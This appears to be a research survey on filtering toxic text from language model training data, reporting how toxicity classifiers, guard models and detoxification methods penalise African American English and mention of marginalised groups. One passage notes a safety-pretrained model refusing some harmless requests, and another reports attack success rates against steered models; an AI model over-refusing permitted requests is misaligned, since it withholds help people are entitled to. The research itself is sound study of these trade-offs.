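Apertus's builders did not apply their toxicity filter to FineWeb-Edu because they considered its selection for educational value strict enough. Evidence on other quality filters makes this assumption doubtful. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained two classifiers in the style of GPT-3's filter and applied them to web text that mentioned real people. They then checked whether these classifiers removed the sentences that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged.

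The classifier that favoured text resembling Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of the flagged ones. The one based on pages recommended on Reddit kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Both classifiers therefore increased the proportion of flagged sentences in the remaining text. Some of the flagged sentences were presumably harmless, and a filter for educational value may behave differently. But a builder who wants less toxic text should measure toxicity directly instead of relying on a quality score.

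The choice of toxicity classifier also affects how much text a filter removes, and which text. On the same text, Google's Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, a program called profanity-check flagged 2,155 and Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649. Although the last two flagged similar numbers of sentences, profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged.

### How 16 filters score African American English

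Deas and colleagues tested whether these filters treat dialects differently by running 16 of them on the same web pages. They included a language identifier, Dolma's toxicity classifier, several classifiers that look for resemblance to sources such as Wikipedia or books, a perplexity filter and language models that rate text directly. The pages came from RedPajama-v2, a large and lightly filtered collection of web text. The dialect-alignment model scored half of the pages at least 0.8 for AAE and the other half at least 0.8 for White-aligned English, which the researchers used as a proxy for standard American English.

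Thirteen of the 16 filters, including the language identifier and the toxicity classifier, gave the AAE pages lower average scores, which makes those pages more likely to be removed. Two of the other three were classifiers that use Wikipedia as an example of good text. This is surprising, since Wikipedia contains little dialect. A possible explanation is that many of the "AAE" pages were about rappers and their songs, which are also common subjects on Wikipedia.

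That possibility affects the whole experiment. In C4, native speakers found AAE features in fewer than a third of the texts that scored 0.8 or more, and the proportion may be similar in RedPajama-v2. The AAE pages were also about a third shorter on average, and length alone could change some scores. Average scores also do not show how many pages a filter would remove, which depends on the threshold. The experiment is good evidence that most filters disadvantage the kind of page the dialect-alignment model selects, but it does not show how much of the disadvantage comes from dialect.

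A second experiment avoided part of this problem by using AAE from known sources: transcripts of conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts higher than the other two sources, and 12 scored tweets higher than lyrics. The transcripts contain natural AAE but few of the distinctive words found in tweets and lyrics. This suggests that vocabulary, spelling and type of text affect the scores more than AAE grammar does. Such transcripts are rare online, so accepting them adds little AAE to a filtered corpus.

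### How much African American English remains

Deas and colleagues also measured how many documents the dialect-alignment model classed as AAE in finished corpora.

| Corpus | Share of documents classed as AAE |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.08% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama (first version) | 0.007% |
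| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 has the highest share of AAE documents, and the heavily filtered FineWeb-Edu has the lowest, at about one in 110,000. Comparing FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu is most informative, because FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb selected for educational value. That selection cut the AAE share by a factor of about 30. Some of the lost documents must be pages of song titles and search terms, which a filter for educational text ought to remove.

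The other differences are harder to interpret because the corpora also draw on different sources. The first version of RedPajama has the second-lowest share of AAE, although its classifier for resemblance to Wikipedia was one of the few filters that did not give AAE pages lower scores. The figure for RedPajama-v2 is also uncertain. It comes from a sample, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.09% to 0.27%, but the document counts reported alongside it imply 0.39%.

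A higher share of AAE in a corpus does not guarantee that a model will learn how AAE speakers write. For 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features, the judges doubted that the writer was a native speaker. Simply relaxing the filters could therefore add more imitation as well as more real AAE.

The judges probably rejected some genuine writing too. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people judged 21% of AAE texts by human writers to be unnatural or probably not human. In C4, about 36% of the texts with AAE features seemed not to be written by a human. The gap suggests a real problem with the web text, but a smaller one than the 51% figure implies. To represent AAE better, corpus builders would need to choose sources carefully and involve AAE speakers, as Deas and colleagues recommend.

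### What developers disclose

Outsiders can study a filter like this only if its developer describes it. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and identified eight ways of keeping harmful text out of a corpus. Some developers use only trusted sources, or start from pages that people have recommended. Others use quality classifiers, toxicity classifiers, word lists, blocked web addresses or human reviewers. The rest cite only an internal safety policy, so readers learn very little about what the filter removes.

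Language model developers became more open about how they filtered training data, then less so. The makers of early models such as BERT, released in 2018, trained them on sources like Wikipedia and books and paid little attention to harmful content. After a prominent critique of large language models in 2021, more developers designed specific filters and published them. Recent reports tend to be vaguer. The report on Google's Gemma, for instance, says that the filtering "includes both heuristics and model-based classifiers", but does not give enough detail to reproduce it.

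According to the survey, the reports on ten models, including Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, mention no such filtering. This count somewhat exaggerates the problem. It includes GPT-4, although OpenAI's report describes using classifiers and a word list to reduce erotic text in the training data. It also includes Alpaca and Zephyr, whose makers adapted existing models and did no pretraining themselves. The survey chose most models from public leaderboards, so its results represent prominent models better than the field as a whole.

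Several newer open models are exceptions to this trend. Apertus's developers released their toxicity classifiers, and Tucano 2's developers published a score for every document. Droste and colleagues list every source in Soofi S's training data and how often they repeated each one. But much of the filtering took place before they received the data, so anyone who wants to know which dialects the filtering affected would also have to examine Nvidia's classifiers.

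### Which groups the filters flag

Stranisci and colleagues published a broader audit in June 2026. They tested four pretraining filters: the Shutterstock blocklist, the Hatebase list of slurs, Dolma's toxicity classifier, and HateBERT, a classifier adapted to abusive language with posts from banned Reddit communities. They also tested three guard models: Meta's Llama Guard 3, the academic model MD-Judge, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. They used English sentences from Common Crawl, many of which mentioned a gender or a region of origin.

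The table shows how often each system flagged sentences about different groups. It covers only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
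| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

All four systems flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people, and mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Mentions of Central Americans had the highest rates. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of them, compared with 26.2% of mentions of people from other regions and 6.5% of mentions of Western Europeans.

Every sentence had already triggered at least one filter, so these percentages do not show how often a filter flags an ordinary mention of a group. They also mix the effect of the group's name with that of the rest of the sentence. The Shutterstock list, which is mainly sexual vocabulary, flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, so many of them may have come from pornography or sexual advertising. Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1% of the same sentences. The audit's conclusion that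 all the filters over-flag marginalised groups is too broad, because Hatebase flagged sentences about transgender people less often than sentences about cisgender people (3.5% against 5.7%).

The guard models agreed more with the Shutterstock list than with the other filters. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard each had moderate agreement with the list (kappa of about 0.5). A developer who filters a corpus with the list and later adds one of these guard models may therefore suppress some of the same subjects twice.

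To see whether people would make the same decisions, the researchers asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students considered what harm might follow from keeping or removing each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guard model had flagged. Their most common reasons for keeping a sentence were that it contained practical information or expressed a political view.

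These figures probably overstate how often the systems are wrong, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which filters and guard models disagreed. A sentence that only some systems flag is more likely to be harmless than one that they all flag. Two students also cannot represent the range of views on what is harmful, and they did not always agree (kappa was 0.46). Corpus builders would disagree about some of their decisions too, such as their preference for keeping an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad", partly because removing it might leave sex workers unrepresented.

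The audit examined how filters treat text about particular groups, not text written by them. A news report about transgender people may be in standard English, and a message in AAE may not mention any group. A filter could treat text about every group in the audit equally and still remove a disproportionate amount of dialect, so a builder has to test for both kinds of bias.

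## Keeping offensive text and controlling the model afterwards

A builder can instead leave offensive text in the corpus and control the trained model, for example by training it further on harmless text or steering it away from toxic words as it generates text. The main argument for keeping offensive text is that a model recognises abuse less well if it saw little of it in training. This matters for moderation tools, which have to catch insults, and for chatbots, which have to respond sensibly to abusive messages. Keeping the text also preserves dialect that filters would remove, although the later controls can harm the model's handling of dialect too.

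### How filtering affects recognition

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of this trade-off in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, a study of 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They started from C4 without its blocklist, scored every document with the Perspective API, and removed those above a threshold. They also tested the blocklist and an inverse filter that removed only the least toxic documents.

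To measure toxic generation, they had each model continue a set of prompts and counted how often the Perspective API rated the result as toxic. To measure recognition, they trained each model further on labelled examples of hate speech and offensive stereotypes, then tested it on new ones.

| Filter | Share of C4 kept | Recognition | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
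| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Blocklist | 78.6% | −1.8% | −25.6% |

*Average change relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4.*

Filtering reduced toxic generation much more than it reduced recognition. A threshold of 0.5 cut toxic output by about a third and reduced recognition by less than 2%. The larger loss in recognition at 0.3 came mostly from DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. On its hardest set, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. The blocklist reduced recognition as much as the 0.5 threshold did but reduced toxic output less.

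The filtered models also did worse at answering questions unrelated to toxicity, by 2.7% on average at the strictest threshold. Longpre and colleagues note that this may simply be due to the smaller corpus, but the inverse filter also shrank the corpus and improved the answers by 1.7%. The figures for toxic generation probably overstate the benefit of filtering slightly, because the same tool selected the documents and scored the output.

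Two other studies support the claim about recognition. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) built a toxicity classifier on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The classifier's combined score for missed and false detections was 0.78 when the model was trained on ordinary C4 and 0.73 when it was trained on the least toxic 22% of C4.

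In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) continued training a model with a billion parameters on Reddit posts that a toxicity filter had rejected. Training on the whole posts improved recognition, but training on only their harmless sentences, as a control, did not. The improvement therefore came from the toxic text and not just from more exposure to informal writing.

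### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that toxic training text can even make the finished system less toxic. Their reasoning depends on how a model represents concepts. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's activations, so that moving along it makes the text more or less toxic. Because a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

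$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Each *v* is a direction of length 1, so the value is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as another. If the directions for toxicity and informality have an overlap of 0.8, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also pushes them 0.8 units away from informality. The less the two overlap, the less a builder affects informality when suppressing toxicity.

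In a tiny artificial model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, rare concepts became less entangled as Li and colleagues added more examples of them. The researchers expected the same of toxicity in a real language model. They trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. These posts made up between 0% and 25% of each model's training text.

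For these models, they used a less direct test than the entanglement formula. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect toxicity from the activations of each attention head, a component that combines information from different words. With 25% 4chan text, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate on average than without any. But more heads had very accurate probes, which matters because the next step relies on the best heads.

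That next step is activation steering, which works as follows:

1. The builder picks the heads whose activations best separate toxic text from harmless text, in this case 30 of them.
2. For each head, the builder finds the direction that corresponds to toxicity.
3. As the model writes, a program shifts the activations of those heads in the opposite direction. A larger shift gives stronger steering.

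The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the model trained on a corpus that was 10% 4chan text. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and loss measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

| Training text | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
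| C4 only | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. With weak steering, its ToxiGen score fell to 16.25, below both the C4 model's 36.30 and that model's score under strong steering. Toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up ten percent of the training data. Above that proportion, the steered models became more toxic again but remained less toxic than the C4 model.

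The advantage is much smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished web sentences. Medium steering of the 4chan model gave a score of 14.28 at a loss of 2.85, and strong steering of the C4 model gave nearly the same trade-off, with a score of 13.33 at a loss of 2.88. Strong steering also seriously damages the 4chan model, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so perplexity rose from about 14 to 25.

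Results with other controls were mixed. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the ToxiGen score was 38.86 without 4chan text and 27.45 with 10%. After ordinary further training on good answers, the scores were 39.27 and 37.62, so the toxic text hardly helped. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts optimised by a program to draw out harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the C4 model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. But strong steering damaged the 4chan model more, and a damaged model may fail to give a harmful answer because it answers badly.

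These models are very small by current standards, and the best proportion of toxic text may differ in larger ones. Toxicity was also measured only with the Perspective API. Welbl and colleagues found that after strong detoxification, people judged most outputs with a score above 0.75 to be harmless, so small differences between low scores may mean little. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the steering on, but anyone who downloads the model can switch the steering off and get the version that scored 49.50.

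4chan is also not a source of dialect. The blocklist had already removed much of the AAE from the C4 text used to train every model, and adding 4chan posts would not restore it. Relaxing a filter lets in a mixture of abuse, friendly profanity and dialect. Li and colleagues did not test whether steering could suppress the abuse in such a mixture without affecting the rest.

### Labelling toxic text during training

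Instead of hoping that a model will form a clear representation of toxicity, a builder can label the toxic text. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, split a corpus into passages of 2,000 tokens and scored each with the Perspective API. They counted a score of at least 0.5 as toxic and one below 0.1 as harmless, and left passages in between unlabelled. They tested two kinds of label:

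- MEDA puts a number in front of the passage, such as "toxicity: 0.5".
- INST uses a sentence, such as "This is a toxic post."

Only 4.14% of the passages counted as toxic. Some passages at each end of the scale had no label, so that the model would also learn from ordinary text. To use the finished model, the builder puts the harmless label before each prompt, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed that label in training.

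In models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, INST reduced the probability of toxic output by about 61% on average, compared with 17% for replacing the toxic passages with harmless ones. It also made the models slightly better at detecting offensive text. Nearly all of the reduction depended on having the label in the prompt, so a builder who releases the model has to rely on others to include the label.

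Li and colleagues included both methods in their comparison. INST lowered the ToxiGen score from 41.40 to 18.99, close to the result for weak steering of the 4chan model. It had almost no effect on RealToxicityPrompts, where it scored 30.09 and the plain model scored 31.15. This suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the setting, but it doesn't refute the 61% figure, because the two studies used different corpora and measures.

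In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined a newer form of labelling with rewriting. They inserted a warning marker into harmful passages and, when the trained model generates text, used a search procedure to favour continuations unlikely to lead to that marker. They also had a language model turn harmful web pages into explanations, lessons and refusals. In one example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. Together with filtering, these measures cut the success rate of attacks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38.8% to 8.4%, although the model also refused some harmless requests.

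Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues both observe that training a model to behave well after pretraining mostly hides its toxic abilities without erasing them. Maini and colleagues conclude that builders should change how harmful text appears in the corpus, while Li and colleagues favour giving the model a clearer representation of toxicity, which is then easier to suppress. Maini and colleagues' rewriting, like ELMOD's, will probably remove the dialect from any page that a classifier wrongly marks as harmful.

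### Training a model to read words without writing them

Another compromise is to filter single tokens, a method that can also repair a blocklist. Wang and colleagues tested two versions on toxic text. The first, masking, does not train the model to predict the toxic words. The second penalises the model for giving them a high probability. In both, the model has to use the toxic words to predict the harmless words that follow.

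Both versions recognised toxic comments better than a model trained normally on the same Reddit posts, and they produced much less toxic text. Masking worked better as the amount of toxic text grew. The model trained with the penalty was also worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts than the one trained with masking (a perplexity of 17.91 compared with 17.14), which suggests that the penalty discouraged the forum's style along with the abuse.

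The choice of what to mask matters a great deal for dialect. Wang and colleagues scored whole sentences with Dolma's toxicity classifier and masked every sentence that scored above 0.0001. This masked 115 million of the 212 million Reddit tokens they added, and many of those sentences must have been harmless. With a threshold that low, a model could learn to read AAE from social media but get very little practice writing it.

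*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports the most detailed comparison of filtering tokens with filtering documents, though it concerns medical knowledge. In models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering tokens removed as much medical ability as filtering documents and did less damage to related biology knowledge. For the largest model, replacing medical tokens with a placeholder reduced performance on medical text as much as cutting training compute by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with a factor of about 30 for filtering whole documents.

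One result seems to contradict the argument for keeping toxic text. The researchers trained the filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused medical and other questions almost equally often.

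The researchers' explanation is that medical questions contain words the model has hardly been trained on, so it only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxicity is different because most words in a toxic sentence also occur in harmless ones. Even in medicine, the filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. By analogy, a model trained without swear words might recognise profanity as a category but struggle to tell friendly uses from hostile ones, the distinction that matters most for reclaimed slurs.

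### What detoxification does to dialect

Keeping offensive text in the corpus does not protect dialect if the later control treats dialect as toxic. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four ways of detoxifying GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI:

- DAPT trains the model further on harmless text.
- PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations as it writes.
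- GeDi adjusts the probability of each word with the help of a second, smaller model.
- Output filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the one with the lowest toxicity score.

The test used harmless AAE tweets and versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, so both sets had the same content. The first three methods made the model worse at predicting both sets, especially the AAE tweets. (Output filtering leaves the model's own predictions unchanged.) Predictions also got worse for tweets that mentioned minority identities. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 4.3 on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim", compared with 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets.

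The gap also grew with the strength of the control. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on White-aligned English. Under strong GeDi it was almost 400 times as high. A simplified version of GeDi's formula shows how this can happen:

$$p_{\text{new}}(w) \propto p(w) \times p(\text{harmless} \mid w)^{\omega}$$

Here *p(w)* is the original probability of a word, and ω sets the strength. Suppose "finna" and "gonna" are equally likely at first, but the second model rates the text as 50% likely to be harmless with "finna" and 90% with "gonna". With ω = 1, "gonna" becomes 1.8 times as likely as "finna", and with ω = 10, it becomes 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, times as likely. A moderate error in the toxicity scores can therefore almost stop the model from using a dialect word.

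The figure of 400 is an extreme case, and high perplexity does not always mean bad writing. Xu and colleagues therefore also gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and had crowdworkers compare the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. Detoxification generally reduced quality, especially for AAE. Workers judged GeDi's continuation to be the more on-topic one only half as often for AAE prompts as for White-aligned ones. When an AAE prompt described confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, GeDi continued it with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

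Xu and colleagues attribute the bias to the toxicity data. Labellers often mistake AAE for abuse, and many abusive comments mention the minorities they attack, so a classifier learns to associate both dialect and identity terms with toxicity. PPLM, GeDi and output filtering then steer the model's output away from text the classifier rates as toxic. DAPT has no classifier, but its harmless training text contains less AAE for the same reason, so the model loses some of its ability to model the dialect.

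Some of the loss arises simply because the toxicity data came from comments on news sites. All tweets differ from those comments, and AAE tweets probably differ more than White-aligned ones. The sample was also small, with fifty prompts per dialect, but the direction of the result was consistent across the methods and measures.

Filtering the corpus has the same drawback. Welbl and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on versions of C4 filtered with the Perspective API. Before this filtering, loss was higher on AAE tweets than on White-aligned ones (5.53 compared with 4.77), and filtering raised it more for AAE. Filtering also created a gap in loss between sentences about female and male actors, which the original model had predicted equally well. Corpus filters and later controls often rely on similar toxicity classifiers, so both can pass on the same errors.

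Automatic measures of the result can also be inaccurate. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts and generated 25 continuations for each, the Perspective API classified at least one of the detoxified model's continuations as toxic for 22% of AAE prompts and 14% of White-aligned ones. Human raters saw no clear difference between the dialects, though they judged only 100 continuations per dialect.

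Loss, for its part, can hide severe bias when a builder filters finished outputs. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens can rise by no more than

$$-\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

A filter that rejected 99% of a model's AAE outputs would therefore raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most 0.046. This increase is far too small to notice, even though the system would hardly ever write in AAE. A small gap in loss between dialects therefore does not rule out bias, although a large gap is good evidence of it.

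### Whether newer methods avoid the problem

Xu and colleagues predicted that other ways of controlling a model, including prompts and models trained with labels, would have the same bias. Their prediction would apply to INST. If the Perspective API scores AAE as more toxic than it is, the model will learn that AAE seldom follows the harmless label, and a prompt with that label will steer it towards standard English. Prabhumoye and colleagues measured toxicity, general ability, bias detection and the quality of generated text, but those measures do not compare dialects.

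The same is true of the main measures in more recent work. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDETOX*, first train a copy of GPT-2 on hate speech. They then generate text to which the original model assigns a much higher probability than the copy does, and use this text to train other models. They evaluate toxicity, fluency, variety of wording and general knowledge. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, leave the model unchanged and adjust the numbers that represent the prompt until the toxicity score of the output falls below 0.5. They compare methods by toxicity and fluency.

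Their method works with any toxicity scorer, so it inherits that scorer's errors. If a harmless continuation in AAE scores 0.6, the procedure will keep altering the prompt until the model writes something else. Both studies also use perplexity to judge fluency, and language models usually assign lower perplexity to standard English than to AAE, so a method that replaced dialect with standard English could appear to have made the writing more fluent.

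## Labelling what counts as offensive

Many of the errors that toxicity classifiers make on dialect begin with the people who labelled their training data.

### How a toxicity label is made

To build a dataset of labelled posts, developers choose the posts, define what counts as toxic, recruit annotators to apply the definition, and combine their answers into one label per post. Each step can cause dialect to be mislabelled as offensive.

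Few posts are abusive, so annotators who label random posts spend most of their time on harmless ones. One estimate for Twitter is between 0.1% and 3%, depending on the kind of abuse, so 10,000 random tweets might contain as few as ten examples. Researchers therefore search for posts with suspicious words. The Davidson dataset, which a team led by Thomas Davidson published in 2017, began with a search for words from Hatebase. This brought in a disproportionate amount of AAE, which uses some of the listed words often. According to *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021), the dialect-alignment model classes 4,878 of the dataset's tweets as AAE. Annotators had labelled 98% of these hateful or offensive, compared with 80% of the rest. A classifier therefore has only about 100 examples of harmless AAE to learn from.

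Whether profanity alone makes a text offensive depends on the dataset's definition. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) explains that in the Founta dataset, a collection of nearly 100,000 tweets from 2018, "abusive" means strongly impolite, rude or hurtful. A friendly joke with a swear word can fit that description. The Davidson dataset separates hate speech from language that is only offensive, but merging the two into one "toxic" category removes that distinction. About 93% of the tweets in the merged category would be merely offensive.

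Most annotators are crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online and may not know AAE. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "I saw his ass yesterday", where "his ass" means "him" but an outsider can easily read it as an insult. Some annotators may not know English well. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) points out that 48% of the workers who labelled the Founta dataset were in Venezuela, and that the dataset's makers did not consider whether this affected the labels.

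Dataset builders usually combine annotators' answers by majority vote. Voting cancels out occasional mistakes but magnifies a misunderstanding that most annotators share. If each annotator has a 60% chance of taking a certain kind of friendly AAE tweet for an insult, a majority of five independent annotators would mislabel 68% of such tweets. If one of the five knows the dialect, the others can outvote that person.

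### How dialect came to predict offence

Sap and colleagues ran the dialect-alignment model on every tweet in the Davidson and Founta datasets and calculated the correlation between each tweet's AAE score and each label, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.42 with "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta dataset, but only −0.06 and 0.14 with hate speech. Annotators had associated AAE with offensive or abusive language far more than with hate speech, so merging the two categories especially disadvantages AAE.

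They then trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets held out from training. The Davidson classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of White-aligned ones. The Founta classifier wrongly labelled 26.0% of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of White-aligned ones. It made the opposite error more often on White-aligned tweets, labelling as normal 30.5% of those that annotators had marked as abuse, hate or spam, compared with 4.2% of the AAE ones.

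The 46.3% figure is imprecise because the Davidson dataset contains so few harmless AAE tweets. It also depends on the annotators' judgement of which tweets are harmless, and that judgement is in doubt. For a broader test, the researchers applied both classifiers to two other collections, one of tweets sorted by the dialect-alignment model and one of 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 survey participants who had reported their own race, 374 of them African American.

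| Label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets | African American authors | White authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" (Davidson classifier) | 38.7% | 18.5% | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| "Abusive" (Founta classifier) | 24.6% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 7.4% |

*Average probability that the classifier gave each label.*

Both classifiers rated tweets in African American English about twice as likely to be offensive or abusive, and tweets by African American authors about one and a half times as likely.

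### Telling annotators about the dialect

To find out whether annotators would judge differently if they knew the dialect, Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. Of three separate groups, one saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. Each tweet received five ratings from each group. Workers answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could offend anyone.

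| What workers saw | Workers | AAE tweet could offend anyone | AAE tweet offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 110 | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 143 | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 81 | 30.1% | 18.0% |

*Share of "yes" answers.*

When workers knew the dialect, the share of AAE tweets they thought could offend anyone fell by about nine percentage points. Knowing the dialect did not have a statistically significant effect on whether they were offended themselves, but knowing the author's race did.

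The instructions for the second and third groups also explained that the suffix "-ass" and the n-word with a final -a are usually harmless when African Americans use them. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of knowing the dialect from the effect of being told how to interpret it. This hardly matters to someone collecting labels, who can provide both in a few lines of instructions. A bigger problem is that nobody checked the new labels against the judgement of AAE speakers. The instructions may have led some workers to excuse real abuse because it was in AAE.

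### The same pattern in five datasets

Davidson and colleagues tested whether the problem was limited to a few datasets. They trained a simple classifier, based on counts of words and short phrases, on each of five collections of labelled tweets, including Davidson's own. They then ran each classifier on random samples from 1.1 million tweets by users whose language was mostly African American-aligned and 14.5 million by users whose language was mostly white-aligned.

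| Dataset | How its makers found tweets | Annotators | Label | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 17 search terms | The researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem | The same terms | Activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Davidson | Hatebase words | Crowdworkers | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| | | | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Golbeck | 10 search terms | The researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
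| Founta | Random tweets, plus some with Hatebase words | Crowdworkers | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| | | | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

*Share of tweets to which each classifier gave the label.*

The gap appears with every kind of annotator, including the activists Waseem recruited for their expertise. Only the "racism" label in the Waseem and Hovy dataset went to AAE tweets less often, and the classifier hardly ever used it for either group. That dataset is also poor evidence about dialect because, as Sap and colleagues note, one user wrote 99% of its racist tweets and two users wrote 70% of its sexist ones.

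### What annotators believe

Annotators' attitudes also affect their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their politics and beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in AAE and five merely contained swear words. People who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57). They also rated the AAE posts as slightly more racist, but that correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation between annotators. None of the beliefs predicted how offensive people found the AAE posts. People with more traditional values tended to find the swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.25).

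The effects for AAE were clearer in a second experiment, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, probably because these posts could also contain profanity and slurs. Conservative annotators rated the AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, and the link between conservatism and racism ratings was strongest for posts containing the n-word with a final -a. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Black and white annotators did not differ in how they rated AAE in either experiment. Only 13% of annotators in the first experiment and 20% in the second were Black, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed. Still, an annotator's race does not seem to predict well how they will label dialect.

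### Whether the gap is real

The AAE tweets in these studies may really have been more offensive. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the average tweet to be no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and that testing this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms. Davidson and colleagues concede that different rates of abuse could explain some of their results. The dialect measure is also open to doubt, because the same slur can lead an annotator to call a tweet offensive and cause the tweet to be counted as AAE.

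Individual swear words and slurs explain only part of the gap. Sap and colleagues removed the tweets containing each word in turn and recalculated the correlations. Without tweets containing the n-word with a final -a, the correlation between AAE and "hateful" in the Founta dataset fell from 0.14 to 0.05, but the correlation with "abusive" rose slightly, to 0.38. A rough calculation from Davidson and colleagues' figures gives a similar picture. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset called 22.2% of AAE tweets hateful or offensive and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a gap of about 14 points. It flagged practically every tweet with that form of the n-word or with "bitch", and both words are more common in the AAE set. Together they account for about three of the 14 points, although other listed words would add to this.

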